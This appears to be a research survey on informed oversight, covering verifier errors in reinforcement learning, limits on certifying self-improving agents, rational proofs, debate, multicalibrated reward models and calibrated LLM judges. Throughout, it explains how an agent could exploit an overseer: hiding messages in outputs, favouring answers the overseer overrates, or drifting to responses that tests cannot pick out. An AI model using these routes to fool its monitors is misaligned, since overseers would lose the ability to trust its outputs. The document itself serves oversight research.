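*Informed oversight*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, considers an overseer that gives an answer y the score B(y), when the answer's value under the overseer's real goal is U(y). The agent has a reason to maximise U only if it cannot predict when B is too high or too low. If it knows that the overseer overrates a certain kind of answer, it can get a higher score by giving that kind.

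An overseer may be unable to check an agent's output even when the overseer is more capable than the agent. Suppose the overseer wants a string that equals f(x) for some x beginning with 111, where f is a one-way function. The agent can choose such an x and compute f(x), but an overseer that sees only the result would have to invert f to check it. Similarly, an agent might solve a large Sudoku puzzle and submit part of its solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but if there are many solutions, the ones it finds may not match the part the agent submitted.

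Both cases are easy to fix, because the agent can also hand over x or the completed grid. According to a comment on the Arbital page, this fix fails when only bad answers have short proofs. Suppose the overseer wants a picture with no secret message in it. An agent that hid a message could prove it by showing how to decode it, but an agent that hid none has no short proof that the picture is clean.

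*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes combining rare detection with large penalties. If a forbidden action earns 1 point and the overseer detects it once in 1,000 times, a penalty of more than 1,000 points gives the action a negative expected value. But if the overseer can detect a forbidden string f(x) only by guessing a 40-bit x, the penalty must exceed a trillion points. An agent that learns only from experience would almost never encounter this penalty.

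The overseer could inspect the agent's reasoning as well as its answer. Arbital notes that this requires the overseer to understand something about how the agent thinks.

### Two worlds with the same training record

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) ask whether an overseer could discover a pass-or-fail verifier's mistakes by studying the training run. They assume the verifier passes every correct response but may also pass some wrong ones.

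Suppose a coding agent trains on problems with ten tests each. In one possible world, every program that passes the tests is correct, while in another, some passing programs fail on inputs that the tests omit. If training starts with the same policy, problems and random seed in both worlds, the agent writes the same first program, the tests give the same result, and the training algorithm makes the same update. Every later step is then also the same, so the two training records are identical, even if they include every response, parameter and gradient.

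A monitor that reads only this record must reach the same verdict in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. Making random choices doesn't help, because a monitor that raises the alarm 90% of the time in the world with wrong programs also raises a false alarm 90% of the time in the other.

Even an overseer that knows some accepted responses are wrong cannot tell from the record which ones. For any accepted response, there is a possible world in which the monitor mislabels it at least half the time. Moya and colleagues also prove that no correction to training based only on the record can guarantee fewer wrong responses without also losing correct ones. In another world with the same record, the correct and wrong responses are swapped, so a correction that helps in one world hurts in the other.

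The proof puts no limit on the monitor's computing power, so more computation cannot help. However, the proof covers every standard of correctness, including absurd ones. A monitor that understands programming can rule out any standard under which deleting the tests counts as solving the problem. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge can invalidate their argument, but it has to come from somewhere other than the verifier.

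One source is an *audit*, which reveals whether a particular accepted response is really correct. The paper's method uses audits to lower the probability of the wrong responses they find. Before applying this adjustment, it removes the part that would change how fast the pass rate is rising, so the probability taken from wrong responses goes to correct ones.

To test it, the researchers trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which those two were right and the rest were wrong. The table shows the results on new problems.

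| Training | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| verifier only | 2.2% |
| verifier, with audits of a quarter of accepted responses | 95.2% |
| verifier, with audits of all accepted responses | 97.2% |

With the verifier alone, 99.4% of responses passed, but nearly all of them were wrong. The starting policy also matters. In simulated one-step tasks, when 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, training increased both the pass rate and the number of correct responses. When half were wrong initially, correct responses became rarer throughout the run.

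Using a quarter of the audits worked nearly as well as using all of them, which is encouraging for an overseer that can judge responses only with great effort. But the audits in this experiment were always right, so they don't help with tasks where the overseer can't find the right answer no matter how much effort it makes.

### Can a program certify every improvement?

An overseer may have to judge a whole new agent instead of a single response, for example when an AI system proposes changes to its own code. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no program can judge every possible agent perfectly. The paper considers a *certifier*, a program that always stops and either accepts or rejects a proposed replacement for the current agent.

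The proof needs only a simple goal. An agent scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Suppose the current agent scores 0. The proposed replacement runs the certifier on its own code, then outputs 0 if the certifier accepts it and 1 if the certifier rejects it. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. If the certifier accepts the replacement, the replacement scores 0 and is no better than the current agent, and if the certifier rejects it, the replacement scores 1 and the certifier has missed a real improvement.

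Asking the overseer only to pick one improvement from a list of proposals does not help, because the list can contain a single candidate that scores 0 if the overseer picks it and 1 if it does not. Letting the certifier make random choices doesn't help either. If it were right at least two-thirds of the time on every proposal, another program could always be right by running it with every possible sequence of coin tosses and taking the majority verdict. Keeping the certifier secret makes the bad proposal harder to find, but the proposal still exists.

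Moser and colleagues stress that these are worst-case results about agents that may run forever. Practical tests have time limits. If an agent scores 1 only when it outputs 1 within T steps, a certifier can run it for T steps and check the output. The self-referential trick then fails because the replacement would have to run the certifier inside itself, which takes more than T steps.

This escape depends on the certifier having more time than the agent. If the certifier runs for much less than T steps, the replacement has time to run the certifier and then do the opposite, so the certifier must be wrong about some replacements. This is an inference from the proof, using the standard argument that computers can solve more problems when given more time.

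A time limit on the test can also let the score rise while the agent becomes able to solve fewer tasks. Suppose an agent can solve 20 tasks, but too slowly for the test, so it scores 0. Each update makes the agent fast enough to pass on one task and unable to solve another that it used to solve slowly. After ten updates, the test score has risen from 0 to 10 and the number of tasks the agent can solve has fallen from 20 to 10, even though the certifier was right about the test score every time. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

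An overseer can avoid all bad updates by accepting only those that come with a proof of improvement. Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself, works this way. But for the simple goal above, any such overseer misses infinitely many real improvements. Proving that an update is better requires proving that the current agent will never output 1, which is sometimes true but unprovable.

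### Paying for true answers

An overseer that can choose how to pay the agent can sometimes get answers that it couldn't compute or check itself. In the *rational proofs* that Azar and Micali introduced in 2012, the agent is a prover that lies to the overseer, or judge, only if lying earns it a larger payment. Ordinary interactive proofs, by contrast, have to withstand a prover that will do anything to deceive the judge, as Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015) explain in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*.

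Suppose a judge wants to know what fraction p of all possible assignments satisfy a logical formula with 100 variables. Counting them by brute force would take about 10³⁰ checks. Instead, the agent reports a fraction q, and the judge picks one assignment at random and checks it. Let b be 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not. The judge pays by *Brier's rule*, a standard way of scoring forecasts:

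payment = 1 − (b − q)².

Since b is 1 with probability p, the average payment works out at

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when q = p. An agent that maximizes its average payment therefore reports the true fraction, even though the judge checks only one assignment.

The difficulty is that small errors cost almost nothing, because the loss is the square of the error.

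| Error in the reported fraction | Average loss if the maximum payment is $1 | Maximum payment needed for a loss of 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 cent | $1 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 cents | $10,000 |
| 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million) | about $10⁻¹² | $11 billion |

Small errors can matter a great deal. If exactly one of the 2¹⁰⁰ assignments satisfies the formula, an agent that reports zero has an average loss of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ but is wrong about whether the formula has a solution.

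A prover may accept a slightly lower payment for a wrong answer if this saves it computation. In *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018) measure this risk by a protocol's *utility gap*. A protocol has a utility gap of u if the prover loses more than 1/u of the maximum payment for any wrong answer, so a smaller u gives a stronger guarantee.

Noisy payments also make tiny losses hard to detect for an agent trained by trial and error. Suppose p is near one half and the agent compares the payments for two reports, one true and one wrong by 2⁻²⁰, using the same random assignments. It would need about a trillion assignments before the average difference was as large as its standard error. With that many checks, the judge could estimate the fraction to similar accuracy without the agent. An agent that can count the assignments and understands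 the payment rule doesn't need these trials.

A different payment rule can widen the difference in payment between right and wrong answers. If the judge only wants to know whether the formula has a solution, it can pay 1 for a satisfying assignment, 1/2 for the answer "there is none", and 0 for an assignment that fails. A wrong answer then always costs the agent 1/2. The 2018 paper proves that a judge with very little memory and few random bits can achieve a constant utility gap for every problem that a fast program could solve by asking, all at once, a fixed number of questions about whether a formula has a solution.

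These theorems assume that the prover can work out the answer. An agent with limited compute may search for a solution, fail to find one, and receive 1/2 for honestly answering that there is none. If the formula described the 256-bit lock that displays f(key), this answer would be wrong, but no feasible agent could do better.

### Two provers and debate

A judge can learn more from two provers if they cannot communicate with each other. In one theorem from the 2015 paper, a judge can pay two cooperating provers so that any wrong answer loses them a constant share of the maximum payment, even for some problems whose solutions are exponentially long. The judge asks them separate questions and compares their replies. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, so two copies of the same model would qualify if they could not communicate once the questions began. But the theorem assumes that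 the provers have unlimited computing power, which no model has.

In *debate*, the agents compete instead. They defend opposite answers before a judge, and the winner earns the reward. Suppose one agent claims a total for a list of a million numbers and the other says it is wrong. The second agent asks for the sums of the two halves. These must add up to the claimed total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of the sums is wrong too. The second agent challenges a wrong sum, and they repeat the process on that half. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge looks it up. The judge does about 20 additions, while an agent needs around a million to be sure which half to challenge.

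Computer scientists have studied similar contests under the name *refereed games*. Chen and colleagues report in the 2015 paper that a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem solvable in exponential time if the contest has polynomially many rounds. This again assumes that the provers have unlimited computing power, and also that one of them is always honest.

In practice, the honest side must be able to find the flaw. If a picture contains an encrypted message, an opponent without the key cannot expose it, so the judge learns nothing from the opponent's silence. An opponent that shares the first agent's knowledge could reveal the key and win, which is one reason to have two copies of the same model debate. The theorems also describe optimal play, but training may produce agents that win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Some evidence suggests that debate is useful despite these problems.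 Moya and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, *Debate training reduces reward hacking in RLAIF*, which used debate in training with rewards from an AI judge.

### Predictions that pass a set of tests

A weaker overseer can also aim for a reward model whose mistakes no test in a chosen class can detect. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) developed this idea in *Outcome Indistinguishability* for predictions such as a patient's chance of surviving five years, adapting it from computational indistinguishability in cryptography.

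Given a predictor, we can simulate an outcome for each patient by tossing a coin with the predicted probability. The predictor is *outcome indistinguishable* if, for every test A in the class,

|P(A accepts x with its real outcome) − P(A accepts x with its simulated outcome)| ≤ ε,

where x is the patient's record. If survival depends on something that no test in the class can work out, a forecast of 50% for everyone may pass, even if each patient's fate was certain from the start. What counts as chance therefore depends on the tests, as it does for other bounded observers.

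A medical board checking the predictor could have one of four levels of access. It could see only patients and outcomes, also see the prediction for each patient, run the predictor on patients of its own choice, or read the predictor's code. For the first two levels, if the tests are circuits with s components, a predictor with around s/ε² components is enough to pass them, however complicated reality is. With tests of a million components and ε = 0.001, that is about a trillion components, before constant factors. If the tests can query the predictor q times, the known bound grows to s·q^(O(1/ε²)), which is far too large to be useful at this ε.

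Passing the tests at the second level is essentially equivalent to *multicalibration*. A predictor is calibrated if about 70% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 70% turn out positive, and likewise for other probabilities. It is multicalibrated if this also holds within every group that the chosen tests can pick out. The weaker first level corresponds to *multiaccuracy*, which requires only that the average prediction in each group is right.

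Ordinary calibration is not enough for a reward model. Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that a predictor that always gives the overall average is perfectly calibrated. As a reward model, it would give every response the same score, so the agent would learn nothing.

A calibrated reward model can also be easy to exploit. Suppose half of an agent's responses are long and half are short, and a reward model gives every response a 70% chance of being correct. If 90% of the short responses and 50% of the long ones are correct, the model is perfectly calibrated overall. But if the agent switches to only long responses, the model will overestimate the agent's accuracy by 20 percentage points. Checking calibration separately for long and short responses would have revealed the problem.

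### From test errors to reward errors

The same reasoning gives a general limit on how wrong a reward model can be about a new policy. This limit is an inference from the definitions of multiaccuracy and outcome indistinguishability.

Let r be the true reward and r̂ the reward model's score, both between 0 and 1. Let π₀ be the reference policy that generated the responses used to check the reward model. A test t gives each response a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose that for every test in the class, the average of t·(r̂ − r) over the reference policy's responses lies between −ε and ε.

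Now consider a new policy π that makes no response more than W times as probable as π₀ does. The ratio w = π/π₀ is then at most W, so t = w/W is between 0 and 1. If this t belongs to the class of tests, the error on the new policy is

E_π[r̂ − r] = E_π₀[w·(r̂ − r)] = W · E_π₀[t·(r̂ − r)],

which lies between −Wε and Wε. In the example with long and short responses, the test for length has an average error of 0.1 and W is 2, which gives the error of 0.2.

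| Largest probability ratio W | Test error ε | Guaranteed limit on the reward error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 5,000 | 0.001 | 5, which guarantees nothing |

The second limit is useless because rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the error can never exceed 1 anyway. A better proof would not fix this. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain response once in 1,000 times, and the reward model gives that response a 1 when it deserves a 0 but is right about everything else. No test can have an error above 0.001, but a policy that always writes this response has a W of 1,000 and a reward error of 1.

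In best-of-n sampling, no response becomes more than n times as probable, so W is at most n. Choosing among 50 responses is therefore safe to within 0.05 if the class contains the corresponding test, but choosing among 5,000 has no guarantee. Reinforcement learning has no built-in limit on how many times as probable a response can become, so the designer would have to cap or measure that ratio.

A weaker overseer is most likely to fail to meet the condition that the test belongs to the class. A capable agent may favour responses that no test in the class can pick out, such as programs with a flaw that only a more capable system would notice. The reward model could then pass every test and still be wrong about almost everything the agent writes, even with a small W.

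A larger class of tests would help, but the reward model may then have to grow too. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) shows that, in general, no small predictor can pass all polynomial-size tests, so predictors have no equivalent of a pseudorandom generator. If the tests have to cover the policies of a much more capable agent, the overseer may not have enough compute for a reward model that passes them.

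Checking the reward model also takes many correct labels. Under a standard statistical bound, measuring the errors of 1,000 tests to within 0.001 with 95% confidence takes about 21 million labelled responses. Fewer may be enough if the reward model rarely errs, but the labels must still be correct, so the informed oversight problem returns for any response the overseer cannot judge.

### Training with a calibrated judge

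*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) tests a simpler kind of calibration in actual training. The judge, a 26-billion-parameter language model, estimates the probability that an answer is correct without seeing the right answer. Because such models can favour whichever option comes first, the judge considers "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders, and the results are averaged. Two further parameters, fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from other models, adjust the judge's probabilities, and the adjusted probability is used as the reward.

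They used this reward to train Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on maths problems for 100 steps. For comparison, they repeated the training with the same settings but other rewards, including one from an ordinary language model of the same size as the judge, with the same adjustments.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| no training | 72.2% |
| random | 72.8% |
| ordinary judge | 75.5% |
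| calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| right answers | 76.9% |

Training with the calibrated judge worked as well as training with the right answers, to within about 2 points. Random rewards had only a small effect, which shows that most of the gain came from the information in the reward. The calibrated judge's advantage over the ordinary judge could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1 points and each reward had only one training run.

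The calibrated judge was also more reliable as the agent changed. Over the 25,600 answers that the agent wrote in training, the calibrated judge's probabilities differed from the actual success rates by 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 14.1 for the ordinary judge. The average reward it gave stayed 4 to 6 points below the agent's true accuracy throughout, so there was no sign that the agent was learning to fool it. But 100 steps of training may not have moved the agent far from its starting policy, and the bound above suggests that a reward model is safest when the agent is still close to that policy.

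The judge was again calibrated on average but made errors within groups. In a separate run on 1,758 problems that the untrained model mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 28% of being correct, but only 17% were. A multicalibrated judge would have to be accurate on hard problems as well as overall. The trained model scored 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% after training on the same problems with the right answers, a difference that could be due to chance.

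The judge had about 15 times as many parameters as the agent, so the experiment does not show what a weaker overseer could achieve, but the results on code suggest how one might fail. In a test on programs written by other models, the judge was right only 74% of the time when it was more than 90% confident. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to the judge reading programs without running them, which means it can miss a rare input on which a program fails. Refitting the two parameters that rescale the judge's probabilities, using 100 labelled programs, reduced the average error in those probabilities from 14.2 to 9.0 percentage points. This made the judge less overconfident, but rescaling can't help it tell a correct program from a faulty one that it finds equally convincing.
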